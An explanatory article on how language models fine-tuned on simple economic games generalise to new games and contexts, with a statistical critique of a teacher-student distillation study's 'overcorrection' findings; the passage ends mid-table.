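# How language models fine-tuned on a fixed set of games behave in new games and social contexts, and why they sometimes overshoot in the ones they were trained on

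## What does it mean for behaviour learned in games to generalise?

A large language model continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment, given the words so far, and picking from among the likely ones. Its developers first train it on a large and varied body of writing. They, or anyone else with access to its parameters (the billions of adjustable numbers inside it), can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower material to change how it answers. Since 2024, several research groups have used simple games from economics to fine-tune models to cooperate, play selfishly, or copy another model's play. A game, in this sense, is any situation in which what a player gets depends on the choices of others as well as its own.

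Generalisation concerns how a model trained on a handful of games behaves in games and settings that were not part of its training. Games are convenient for studying this because the payoffs are in the prompt, so anyone can work out which action serves which aim.

### Four games from four payoffs

In the simplest games two players each choose between two actions, and neither knows the other's choice. The literature labels the actions "cooperate" and "defect", whatever the story around them. Antonioni and Tomassini (2011), in *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games*, give the usual letters for the four payoffs a player can receive: R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating against a defector. A payoff matrix lays them out:

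| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R | S |
| Player defects | T | P |

In a symmetric game the other player faces the same matrix, so these four numbers describe the whole game.

If the four cells contain the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, two comparisons determine the game in the scheme that *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* follows. Comparing T with R shows which move scores higher when the other player cooperates, and comparing P with S shows which scores higher when the other player defects.

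| Game | R | S | T | P | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | defect | defect |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | cooperate | defect |
| Snowdrift | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | defect | cooperate |
| Harmony | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | cooperate | cooperate |

A social dilemma is a game in which the choice that earns each player more can leave all of them worse off. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two business partners can each keep a bargain or cheat on it, and cheating earns one more point whatever the other partner does. Both therefore cheat and get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by keeping the bargain.

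In the Stag Hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is the best choice if the partner does the same and the worst if not, so a hunter who doubts the partner settles for the hare.

Snowdrift is also called Chicken, after two drivers who head for each other and wait for the other to swerve. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* describes the snowdrift version, in which two people are in a car stuck behind a drift and each can shovel or stay inside. Getting home is worth b to each of them, and clearing the road costs c, which they split if both shovel. A lone shoveller gets b − c and the idle passenger gets b. If both shovel, each gets b − c/2, and if neither does, they get nothing. With b = 3 and c = 2, these are the Snowdrift payoffs in the table. Each person does best if only the other shovels, but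 shovelling alone is still better than staying stuck.

Harmony has no such tension, since cooperating gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, call it Prisoner's Delight. It is a useful check because selfish and generous players should both cooperate. When GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, defected in this game, Lorè and Heydari could explain it only as a lapse in rationality or something like spite.

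The Nash equilibrium is the standard benchmark for play in all these games. A player's best response is the strategy that earns them the most given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. It is pure if each player settles on a single action. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one pure equilibrium, mutual defection, and Harmony has one, mutual cooperation. The Stag Hunt has two, one where both players hunt the stag and one where both hunt the hare. Snowdrift also has two, in which either player shovels and the other does not.

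The Stag Hunt and Snowdrift also have a mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises. For that to be stable against a change of mind the two actions must pay the same on average, or the player would simply drop the worse one. Suppose the partner in the Stag Hunt cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then earns 3q, while defecting earns 2q + (1 − q), which is q + 1. These are equal at q = 1/2. Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, give the general form:

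q = (P − S) / (R − S − T + P)

Under this formula, raising the value of a shared stag from 3 to 5 lowers q from 1/2 to 1/4, so players in the mixed equilibrium cooperate less when cooperation is worth more. Caiata and colleagues nonetheless use the mixed equilibrium as the training target whenever a game has several equilibria. By that standard, a model that always hunts the stag is partly wrong, even though two such models would also be playing an equilibrium, and the one that is best for both. Equilibrium play is a debatable reference point. Lorè and Heydari use it as one, but they caution against treating departures from it as irrational, because a model may be responding to the story around the game.

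### How fine-tuning changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a prompt and a wanted answer. For each pair, the training program computes how improbable the answer is under the model and adjusts the parameters slightly to make it more probable. Caiata and colleagues trained 49 small models this way, separately on each of 15 games, with 20,000 generated examples and five passes over them. Each answer was a single letter standing for an action, and they scored the model only on that letter, so the training shaped the choice of action and not the wording of prompts. They drew each letter at random from the equilibrium probabilities. If the equilibrium is to play two actions equally often, about half the examples show each action, and the model fits them best by giving each a probability of one half.

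Reinforcement fine-tuning scores the answers a model produces, so it needs no example answers. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) had Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters, play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, mainly against an opponent that copied the model's previous move. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, makes answers more likely when they earn a higher reward. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's output drifts from that of the original, which keeps its language coherent. One version of the reward was the model's own points in the game, and another was the sum of both players' points. A third subtracted 3 for defecting against a player who had just cooperated and gave 0 for any other permitted action. Every version subtracted 6 for an answer outside the permitted actions.

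Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the number of parameters that either kind of training has to change. Most of a model's parameters sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves these fixed and trains two thin matrices for each large one it adapts. The model adds their product, which has the same shape as the large matrix, to the fixed numbers. The width of the thin matrices is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 32 for it holds about 262,000. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained 58.2 million of 9 billion parameters at that rank, or 0.65 per cent. Tennant and colleagues used rank 64 and reported training about 5 per cent, while Caiata and colleagues trained every parameter of their small models. These differences make the results harder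 to compare, and Nie and colleagues list as an open question whether full fine-tuning would remove some of the failures they found.

In teacher-student training, the example answers come from another model, usually a larger one. In *Large Model Strategic Thinking, Small Model Efficiency*, Lore, Ilami and Heydari (2024) fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model from Meta on a larger Llama 2 model's answers in twenty scenarios, each combining one game with one social context, such as a meeting of two chief executives. The examples included the teacher's reasons for its choices, though Lore and colleagues doubt that those reasons reflect how the teacher actually chose. The student learns the teacher's bad play along with its good play, and success means resembling the teacher, however far the teacher is from equilibrium.

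### How far a test can move from the training

A test case drawn like the training cases is in-distribution, and one that differs from them in some stated way is out-of-distribution. The second label covers very different distances. Running roughly from slight to large, a test can make these changes:

1. The action labels change. Tennant and colleagues trained with "action1" for cooperating and "action2" for defecting, and tested with "action3" and "action4". Caiata and colleagues drew fresh letters and shuffled their order in every example, so that no letter could come to stand for an action.
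2. The payoffs change scale. Lore and colleagues doubled all of them. Nie and colleagues multiplied payoffs by positive numbers and also shifted them.
3. The story changes while the payoffs stay. Lore and colleagues trained on five social contexts, among them a summit between two nations and a talk between friends, and tested on three more.
4. The order of the payoffs changes, and with it the game. Tennant and colleagues took models trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Stag Hunt, Chicken and two other games. Caiata and colleagues tested each model on the 14 games it had not trained on.
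5. The number of players grows, or the choice becomes one of degree. Lore and colleagues used a public goods game, in which each of several players decides how much to put into a common pot. A related step is to add actions: Nie and colleagues trained on matrices with two or three actions per player and tested on up to twenty.
6. The task stops being a game. Tennant and colleagues gave their models prompts that asked for one of the familiar actions but contained no payoffs at all.

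Real tests often combine several of these. The public goods test changed the number of players, the kind of choice and the story, so a difference in behaviour there can't be attributed to any one of those changes.

A model can also pass such tests without having learned anything from the fine-tuning, because the text it first trained on contains many descriptions of famous games and their solutions. Nie and colleagues found that a nine-billion-parameter model solved textbook games perfectly before any fine-tuning. But on anonymous random matrices, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it came close to equilibrium in only 34 per cent of games with two actions per player and 2 per cent of games with five, even counting the best of four attempts. For this reason, Tennant and colleagues kept the words "Prisoner's Dilemma", "cooperation" and "defection" out of their prompts.

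Changing a game's labels or the scale of its payoffs tests for invariance, because these changes are irrelevant and shouldn't affect a model's behaviour. After fine-tuning, the models of Nie and colleagues were close to invariant. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, reordering the rows and columns changed the average reward by 0.019 to 0.054, and shifting and rescaling the payoffs changed it by 0.029 to 0.044.

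It is harder to say whether the story around a game is irrelevant. The story doesn't change the payoffs, but Lorè and Heydari cite earlier experiments in which people played the same game differently when it was presented as a Wall Street venture or as a community endeavour. The language models they tested also responded to the story, shifting most towards cooperation when the other player was a friend. A model that ignores the word "friend" would pass an invariance test, but it may still fail to respond to something its trainers cared about.

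### Why doubling is harmless and a swap is not

The amount of text that changes is a poor guide to how much the game has changed. Here is the Prisoner's Dilemma from above, once with every payoff doubled and once with T and R exchanged:

| | Original | All payoffs doubled | T and R swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (R) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Player cooperates alone (S) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player defects alone (T) | 3 | 6 | 2 |
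| Both defect (P) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gain from defecting against a cooperator | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Gain from defecting against a defector | +1 | +2 | +1 |

A prompt that shows the full payoff matrix for both players contains eight numbers. Doubling the payoffs changes six of them but leaves the best action, and therefore the equilibrium, unchanged. Swapping T and R changes only four but turns the game into a Stag Hunt, in which the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. Swapping P and S as well produces Harmony, in which defecting is a mistake whatever the other player does. A model that had learned only to defect when it sees numbers like these would play the doubled game correctly but would wrongly defect in Harmony.

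Doubling a player's payoffs doesn't change its best responses, because the player compares its own actions while holding the other player's choice fixed. Multiplying all its payoffs by the same positive number scales the differences between them without changing their signs, and an added constant cancels out. The constant can depend on what the other player does. In an example from *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021), a player's best responses stay the same if she receives ten extra dollars whenever her opponent plays his third strategy. Tewolde also proves that, among transformations that act on each payoff separately, only positive scaling plus constants that do not depend on the player's own action preserves the equilibria of every game it applies to.

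### An action, a rule, a value or a habit

That theorem concerns players who care only about their own payoffs, but a trainer may have wanted something else. If each player in the original Prisoner's Dilemma gets 3 extra points whenever the other defects, R stays at 2 and T at 3, but S rises from 0 to 3 and P from 1 to 4. A selfish player still earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. But a player who wants the highest total would switch from cooperating to defecting. In the original game, mutual cooperation yields a total of 4 points and mutual defection 2. In the altered game, mutual cooperation still yields 4, but the total is 6 if one player defects and 8 if both do.

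Suppose now that a model has learned to cooperate in the original game, and that its partner in the altered game cooperated last time. What it ought to do depends on what its trainers meant to teach:

| Intended lesson | Original game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| An action: cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| A rule: never defect against a player who has just cooperated | cooperate | cooperate |
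| A value: make the total as high as possible | cooperate | defect |
| Another model's habits | as the teacher does | as the teacher does |

If the partner defected last time, the action and the rule also differ, because the rule then permits either choice. The answer in the last row is unknown until someone runs the teacher on the altered game. Nothing in the original game distinguishes these lessons, so a model trained only on that game has no evidence for one over another.

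Tennant and colleagues ran into this problem with a model they trained to maximise the sum of both players' points. It kept cooperating in nearly every case, including in a coordination game where the highest total required defection. Cooperation carried over almost perfectly, but the model generalised badly when judged by the total points it was trained to maximise. They suggest that it learned a bias towards cooperating because it had only seen a game where mutual cooperation was optimal, though they allow that it may simply have been unable to take the opponent's previous move into account.

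The same ambiguity arises with selfish training. A model that learns equilibrium play from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone may have learned to defect, or to pick whichever action has the higher payoff whatever the other player does. In Harmony, where cooperating always has the higher payoff, the first rule would lead it to defect and the second to cooperate.

What the student is meant to learn also affects what counts as overshooting. Suppose a teacher cooperates in Harmony 80 per cent of the time, its untrained student 60 per cent, and the student after training 95 per cent. The student has overshot by 15 points if it was meant to copy the teacher's habits, but it has improved on its teacher if it was meant to play the game well.

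## What happened when a small model was trained on twenty scenarios?

Social simulations can require many artificial players, and running a large language model for each one is expensive. Lore and colleagues therefore tried to train a small model to play like a large one. In a study posted in August 2024 and later revised, they reported that the small model's play became more like the large model's, even in games and stories it had not trained on. They also reported that in a few training scenarios its play shifted too far or in the wrong direction. They describe what they transferred as some form of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and desires to others.

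Both models belong to Meta's Llama 2 family, released in 2023. Lore and colleagues acknowledged at the time that it was no longer the state of the art. They chose it because it behaved least erratically in their tests and was easier to fine-tune, and they expected their main findings to hold for newer models. Llama 2 has long been superseded, so the exact rates below are a poor guide to how a current model would respond. The model's age doesn't affect whether the tests support the conclusions.

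### Four games in five stories

The teacher had 70 billion parameters and the student 7 billion. The games were the four described above, with Harmony under the name Prisoner's Delight. Lore and colleagues set each game in five social contexts, which they took over from Lorè and Heydari:

- a summit between the leaders of two nations
- a meeting between the chief executives of two firms
- a conference where two industry leaders commit to environmental rules
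- a discussion between two team members who want the same promotion
- a talk between friends who are looking for a compromise

The twenty scenarios paired each of four games with each of five contexts. The question described the game, and the context went in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the question.

Lore and colleagues gave the teacher each scenario 300 times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and asked for a choice and the reason for it. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next piece of text, to 0.8. Near 0, the model nearly always picks the most probable piece, and at 1 it samples in proportion to its own probabilities. At 0.8 the teacher can make different choices when given the same prompt, so the 300 answers give a cooperation rate, the share of answers in which it chose the cooperative action.

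Lore and colleagues used LoRA to train the student on these answers, then compared its play before and after training. They again used 300 answers per scenario, but this time they asked only for the choice.

The training set had up to 6,000 answers but only twenty distinct prompts, so a student could match the teacher on all of them by memorising twenty cooperation rates, without understanding any game. Including reasons in the answers may also have weakened the training on the choice itself. If every word of an answer had equal weight in training, as is usual, the choice was a small part of what the student had to fit.

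### The two models before training

The untrained student played almost the same way in every game and context. Lore and colleagues describe its play as close to random, with a marked bias towards cooperating. The few differences between scenarios made little sense. It cooperated less among friends than in nearly every other context, and in Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating always gives a higher payoff, it cooperated least when the other player was a friend.

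The teacher's choices varied with both the game and the story, which is why Lore and colleagues thought it worth copying.

### About half the gap, with four exceptions

Lore and colleagues measured success with an improvement score, the share of the gap between the untrained student and the teacher that training closes. If the untrained student cooperates 80 per cent of the time, the teacher 40 per cent and the trained student 60 per cent, the score is 50 per cent. If training took the student past the teacher, to 30 per cent, the score would be above 100 per cent, which is overcorrection. If the student instead moved away from the teacher, to 90 per cent, the score would be below 0, which is exacerbation.

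In the revised version of their paper, Lore and colleagues report that training closed an average of 46 per cent of the gap in the training scenarios, 18 per cent in new contexts and 28 per cent in new games. The first version gives the average for the training scenarios as 46 per cent in its abstract but 18 per cent in its results section. The second figure looks like a drafting slip, since the same version describes the improvement in new contexts as much lower than in the training scenarios.

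Even closing 46 per cent of the average gap is a modest result, because the student had only twenty scenarios to learn and was scored on the same ones. Scores varied widely between scenarios, and in four of them Lore and colleagues saw the student do something other than move part of the way toward its teacher's behaviour.

| Scenario | First version | Revised version | Trained student's cooperation rate |
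|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift, friends | overcorrection in a chart caption, exacerbation in the text | overcorrection | 0.76 |
| Prisoner's Delight, promotion | overcorrection in a chart caption, exacerbation in the text | not named | 0.74 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, promotion | exacerbation, with more defection after training | exacerbation, with more cooperation after training | 0.75 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, friends | no learning, with less cooperation after training | not named | 0.75 |

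In the revised version, the untrained student cooperated most in Snowdrift among friends, the teacher somewhat less, and the trained student least. The trained student overshot the teacher but still cooperated in 76 per cent of its answers, so all three rates were in the top quarter of the scale.

The result for Prisoner's Delight between rivals for a promotion is odder. If the chart caption is right, the teacher cooperated less than the untrained student, although defecting is always a mistake in this game. A perfect improvement score would therefore have meant worse play. After training, the student cooperated even less than the teacher.

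The Prisoner's Dilemma between the same rivals is harder to interpret, because the two versions of the paper contradict each other. In the first, Lore and colleagues report that training made the student defect more. In the revision, they report that it made the student cooperate more, even though the teacher cooperated less than the untrained student had. The trained student's cooperation rate of 0.75 is consistent with either account. They don't give the other two models' rates as numbers in either version, so we can't tell which is right.

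Lore and colleagues did not determine the causes, but suggested the high temperature and the model's limits as possibilities. They found it somewhat encouraging that half of the irregular cases were overcorrections, since a model that overshoots has at least moved in the right direction. The next section examines how much of the overshoot is real, given the sampling error and how the score behaves when the gap is small.

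### New stories around the same games

For the first test outside the training set, Lore and colleagues combined the same four games and payoffs with three new contexts, labelled "sports", "ventcap" and "roomsharing", to make twelve new scenarios. In every one, the trained student's cooperation rate lay between the untrained student's and the teacher's, so there was no overcorrection or exacerbation. However, the average improvement fell to 18 per cent.

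In the sports context, the teacher defected every time except in Prisoner's Delight. Lore and colleagues suggest that it interpreted the sports story as hostile and played accordingly. The student could not have overshot in three of the twelve scenarios, because the teacher's cooperation rate there was already zero. The absence of overshooting in new contexts is therefore weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

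A score of 18 per cent also leaves the student far from such a teacher. If a student started at a cooperation rate of 80 per cent and closed 18 per cent of the gap to a teacher that never cooperates, it would still cooperate about 66 per cent of the time. A simulation of sporting rivals that used the small model would therefore have mostly cooperative players, while one that used the large model would have none.

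The student improved most in Prisoner's Delight with the roomsharing story and least in the Stag Hunt with the ventcap story. Lore and colleagues explain this by whether the story and the game's payoffs favour the same behaviour. In the first pairing, both favour cooperation. In the second, the ventcap story, which they regard as the most antagonistic of the three, works against the trust that the Stag Hunt requires. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. The severity of the dilemma did not predict improvement either. The Stag Hunt gives players more reason to cooperate than the Prisoner's Dilemma or Snowdrift does, yet the student improved least in it of the four games.

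They concluded that the small model does more than imitate its training data and can generalise to new contexts. The results do show that training affected its behaviour beyond the twenty prompts. But a student can land between its old behaviour and the teacher's without having learned to tell one situation from another. For example, a student that dropped from cooperating 85 per cent of the time to 72 per cent, whatever the prompt, would close 37 per cent of the gap to a teacher at 50 per cent and 65 per cent of the gap to a teacher at 65 per cent. Ruling this out requires checking whether the trained student treats different games differently.

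### Doubled payoffs

The second test provides the numbers for that. Lore and colleagues kept the five original contexts and doubled every payoff in the four games. As this only changes the units, they expected a player with a grasp of strategy to carry on as before. Their table gives the trained student's cooperation rates in the twenty training scenarios and in the doubled versions. Here they are with the original first and the doubled version second, along with averages for each game:

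| Context | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Snowdrift | Prisoner's Delight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.70 |
| Chief executives | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.76 |
| Environment | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.72 |
| Promotion | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.76 |
| Friends | 0.75 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
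| Average | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.74 |

Lore and colleagues compared the two rates in each pair and flagged eight of the twenty differences as statistically significant. They attributed most of these to noise and concluded that the student recognises a game it has seen before when only the units have changed.

Their case for stability is stronger than their table suggests. They used a one-sided test, which flags a difference if chance alone would produce one at least that large in a chosen direction less than 5 per cent of the time. But they tested for a fall where the rate fell and a rise where it rose, so chance could trigger a flag in either direction. About two of the twenty rows would therefore be flagged even if doubling had no effect.

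Eight is still well above two, but the standard errors seem too small. The table lists them as 0.02 to 0.03, which matches the sampling error of one set of 300 answers. Each row compares two such sets, and the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.037. With that figure, only the Stag Hunt between chief executives passes the test and the Stag Hunt among friends narrowly misses it, which is about what chance would produce.

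So the student's behaviour barely changed when the payoffs doubled, but a model whose choices don't depend on the payoffs at all would also pass this test. The untrained student, which Lore and colleagues describe as almost indifferent to the game, would presumably have passed too, although the table has no figures for it. If so, passing the test doesn't show what training added.

In the promotion context, the trained student cooperated at a rate of 0.75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.74 in Prisoner's Delight. A selfish player would never cooperate in the first game and always cooperate in the second, a gap of 100 percentage points. Across all five contexts, the student cooperated 2 points more often in Prisoner's Delight than in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the original payoffs, and 4 points more often with doubled payoffs. The combined gap of 3 points is based on 3,000 answers per game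 and is probably more than noise, so the student may have learned to distinguish the games slightly.

The context influenced the student's cooperation more than the payoffs did, mostly because the student cooperated less in the environmental context. Its average cooperation rate in the training games was 0.65 in that context and 0.73 to 0.75 in the other four. The sixteen rates from those four contexts range from 0.70 to 0.79. A model that cooperated 74 per cent of the time whatever the prompt would show about the same spread in samples of 300 answers.

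One result suggests the student learned something more specific. Before training, it cooperated less in Prisoner's Delight among friends than in the same game in any other context. After training, it cooperated most in this scenario, at a rate of 0.79, which fits because both the payoffs and the story favor cooperation. But when the payoffs doubled, the rate fell to 0.74, which matches its overall rate.

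Cooperating about equally often in every game counts against the student because its goal was to match the teacher, and Lore and colleagues report that the teacher adapted to the game. In the sports context, the teacher cooperated in Prisoner's Delight but never in the other three games. Lore and colleagues described the student before training as having a general bias towards cooperation with little regard for game or context, and that description still fits it fairly well afterwards.

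### A public goods game

In the third test, both the game and the story were new. Lore and colleagues used a public goods game, which they describe as a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. In the standard form, players contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied and split equally among them, regardless of how much each put in. The group does best if everyone gives everything, but each player gets back less than one unit for every unit given, so a selfish player gives nothing.

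The teacher gave 7 units in all 300 of its answers. The untrained student gave 5.49 on average and the trained student 5.92. The rise of 0.43 is far larger than sampling error would explain, and it closes 28 per cent of the gap between the untrained student and the teacher. Lore and colleagues quote the same improvement for new games, so their figure seems to come from this single scenario, not from the twenty with doubled payoffs.

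They take the result as evidence that the student kept an improved understanding of cooperation, but they concede that larger donations may not reflect better strategic thinking. They attribute the teacher's generosity to the game's friendly setting. A selfish player would have moved toward smaller donations. The standard deviation of the student's answers also rose slightly, from 0.86 to 0.99, while the teacher's answers did not vary at all.

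A general tendency towards generosity could explain the higher donations, even if the student didn't model the game at all. But training made the student less cooperative in Snowdrift among friends and, according to the first version, in Prisoner's Delight between rivals. Perhaps the student did respond to something in the new story, as Lore and colleagues believe. One scenario isn't enough to tell. They would have needed at least a second, with the same friendly story but payoffs that reward giving, to see whether the student's choices change with the payoffs.

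### What has happened to the study since

Lore and colleagues acknowledge that they used one data set of one size, so they don't know whether more examples would have helped. They recommend larger samples because answers at high temperature vary so much. They put the results by scenario in a supplementary document, which is missing from the posted file of the paper, and they offer the data only on request. Without the teacher's and the untrained student's rates in each scenario, readers can't recompute the improvement scores or resolve the contradiction between the two versions.

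The paper seems to have no journal version. In 2026 the website of MAGICS Lab, the authors' research group at Northeastern University, still listed it as a preprint under review. The abstract of Lorè's doctoral defence, in Network Science Institute's *Dissertation Defense* (2025), still makes the same claim, that the work transfers strategic reasoning from the large model to the small one and preserves its decision patterns.

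No one seems to have independently replicated the study by Lore and colleagues. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites it among promising ways to give small models some theory of mind, but does not retest it. A related Princeton thesis, *Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior* (2026), tested twelve models on over 2,400 games with two players and two actions each, asking them to predict how often people choose each action. The thesis treats it as an open question whether fine-tuning on behaviour produces strategic understanding or only a surface match, and the study's twenty scenarios do not answer it either.

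## Is overcorrection a real effect or a product of the measure?

Lore and colleagues use "overcorrection" for any improvement score above 1, and a score can pass 1 for reasons unrelated to how hard training pushed the student. Two such reasons are probably enough to explain the overshooting in their study. The trained student cooperated at nearly the same rate in most scenarios, and the score becomes unreliable when the teacher and the untrained student already play alike.

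Write u for the cooperation rate of the untrained student, t for the teacher's and s for the trained student's. Then

improvement score = (s − u) / (t − u)

Lore and colleagues preferred this score to a plain difference because it accounts for how similar the two models were at the start. Their average of 46 per cent is a score of 0.46.

The kind of result depends only on which of the three rates lies in the middle. If it is the trained student's, the score is between 0 and 1. If it is the teacher's, the score is above 1 (overcorrection), and if it is the untrained student's, the score is below 0 (exacerbation). Here are three invented cases:

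| Case | Untrained | Teacher | Trained | Score | Score if the trained student were at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcorrection | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Exacerbation | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Partial improvement | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The student with a score of 1.8 overcorrects but ends up 4 points from its teacher, while the student with a score of 0.37 partly improves but is still 22 points away. So a student that overcorrects can match its teacher much better than one that partly improves.

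### One rate for every scenario

The last column of the table replaces the three trained students with a single one that cooperates 75 per cent of the time whatever the prompt. This student still produces all three kinds of result. If the cooperation rates of the untrained student and the teacher are on opposite sides of 75 per cent, the result is partial improvement. If they are on the same side, the result is overcorrection when the teacher's rate is nearer to 75 per cent and exacerbation when the untrained student's is nearer.

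The published rates fit this account well. In the two irregular cases that the revised paper names, the student's rate fell to 0.76 in Snowdrift among friends and rose to 0.75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma between rivals for a promotion.

Lore and colleagues also report that the student defected more after training in some versions of Prisoner's Delight, and they take this as a sign that context has a complex influence. A simpler explanation would be that the student learned to cooperate at about the same rate in every scenario. If that rate is near 0.74, the student will defect more wherever it used to cooperate more than that, including in scenarios where defecting is a mistake.

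Outside the environmental context, the student's sixteen rates vary no more than expected by chance. Their standard deviation is 0.023, and samples of 300 answers with the same underlying rate would give about 0.025. The environmental rates are too low to be chance, so the student seems to have had one underlying rate in that context and another in the others.

A common rate is a close approximation, but it fits less well when the payoffs are doubled. The rates in the same sixteen scenarios then have a standard deviation of 0.037, compared with the 0.026 expected by chance. Most of the excess comes from the Stag Hunt between chief executives, where the rate fell to 0.63.

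A student that had learned to tell the games apart might look like the Llama 2 model in an earlier experiment. Lorè and Heydari gave that model the same four games in the same five contexts, with 300 answers each, and compared the games within each context using a two-tailed test of the difference between two rates. The model played all four games differently in the summit, chief executive and promotion contexts. When the same test is applied to the trained student's published rates, only one of the 30 pairs of games (six in each context) differs at the 5 per cent level. That pair is Prisoner's Delight and the Stag Hunt among friends, and chance alone would produce one or two such differences.

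A student that settles at a common rate without learning anything about the scenarios could also produce the even split between overcorrections and exacerbations that Lore and colleagues found encouraging. In cases where the other two models' rates are both above or both below the student's, about half will be overcorrections and half exacerbations if neither model is generally nearer to the student's rate.

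### How noisy the score is

Each rate is an estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a rate p from n independent answers as √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.026 for a rate of 0.72 and 300 answers. For two models sampled separately, the standard error of the difference between their rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. This gives the 0.037 already used for the doubled payoffs.

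Now suppose the teacher and the untrained student differ by 0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.02 to 0.12. The interval includes zero, so we can't tell which of the two cooperates more. That means we also can't tell which direction counts as improvement, so dividing by this gap gives a number with little meaning.

This is a general problem with ratios. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that an estimated ratio is unreliable when its denominator is noisy and too close to zero. If the denominator is normally distributed, the ratio has neither an expected value nor a variance. He recommends Edgar Fieller's method. If the true score were k, then (s − u) − k(t − u) would be zero apart from sampling error, so the confidence set contains every k for which this expression is not significantly different from zero. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) derives the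 same sets geometrically and shows that they are exact for normally distributed data. The normal distribution is a good approximation for rates based on 300 answers.

With 300 answers per model, Fieller's method gives these results for the three invented cases:

| Case | Score | Values the data cannot rule out (95 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Overcorrection | 1.8 | everything above 0.64 and everything below −5.5 |
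| Exacerbation | −0.5 | −3.8 to 0.16 |
| Partial improvement | 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.55 |

Only the last case is informative. The score of 1.8 is compatible with a student that closed 70 per cent of the gap, copied the teacher perfectly, or overshot by ten times the gap. The confidence set has no upper limit because the gap between the teacher and the untrained student is not significantly different from zero. Franz gives this as the exact condition for an unbounded set. He also cites a theorem that any method which always returns finite limits can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level, unless the true ratio is limited in range.

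Even a perfect student, whose true rate equals the teacher's, would often appear to overshoot, because its sampled rate is as likely to fall beyond the teacher's as short of it. When the gap is wide, it would score above 1 about half the time. For a true gap of 0.05 and rates near 0.72, the normal approximation gives a 44 per cent chance of apparent overcorrection, the same chance of apparent partial improvement and a 12 per cent chance of apparent exacerbation. A perfect student would be expected to show overcorrection in eight or nine of twenty such scenarios. If Lore and colleagues saw only a few cases of overcorrection, it was probably because their student usually stopped well short of its teacher.

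Averaging does not necessarily help. In the extreme case Franz describes, where numerator and denominator both vary independently around zero, the average of many ratios is no more informative than a single one. The three invented cases show a milder version of the problem. Their scores average 0.56, but dividing the total movement towards the teacher (0.09 − 0.05 + 0.13) by the total gap (0.50) gives 0.34. The difference comes mostly from the overcorrection case, which has the smallest gap and the largest score. If the 46 per cent is an average of scenario scores, a few scenarios with small gaps could have shifted it a lot.

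Medical researchers have had the same problem with a similar measure, the proportion mediated. This is the share of a treatment's effect that works through an intermediate step, such as the part of a drug's benefit that comes from lower blood pressure. According to *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, the proportion mediated needs large samples, large effects or both to give unbiased estimates. In simulations in *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, the proportion was implausible when there was no total effect to divide by, and it varied widely when the total effect was weak.

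*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* goes further and states that a proportion below 0 or above 1 has no meaningful interpretation. That would be too strict for teacher-student training, because a student can go past its teacher. But the evidence for this has to come from the rates themselves, because the size of the ratio is a poor measure of how far the student went.

### Why new stories produced no overshooting

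Lore and colleagues take the lack of irregular cases in new contexts as a sign that fine-tuning makes the model more stable there. But the student model also closed less of the gap to its teacher in those contexts, which made it less likely to overshoot the teacher by chance.

The table gives the chance that the trained student's sampled rate falls beyond the teacher's, with 300 answers each and a standard error of 0.037 for the difference:

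| True gap between untrained student and teacher | Student closes 46 per cent | Student closes 18 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23 per cent | 13 per cent |
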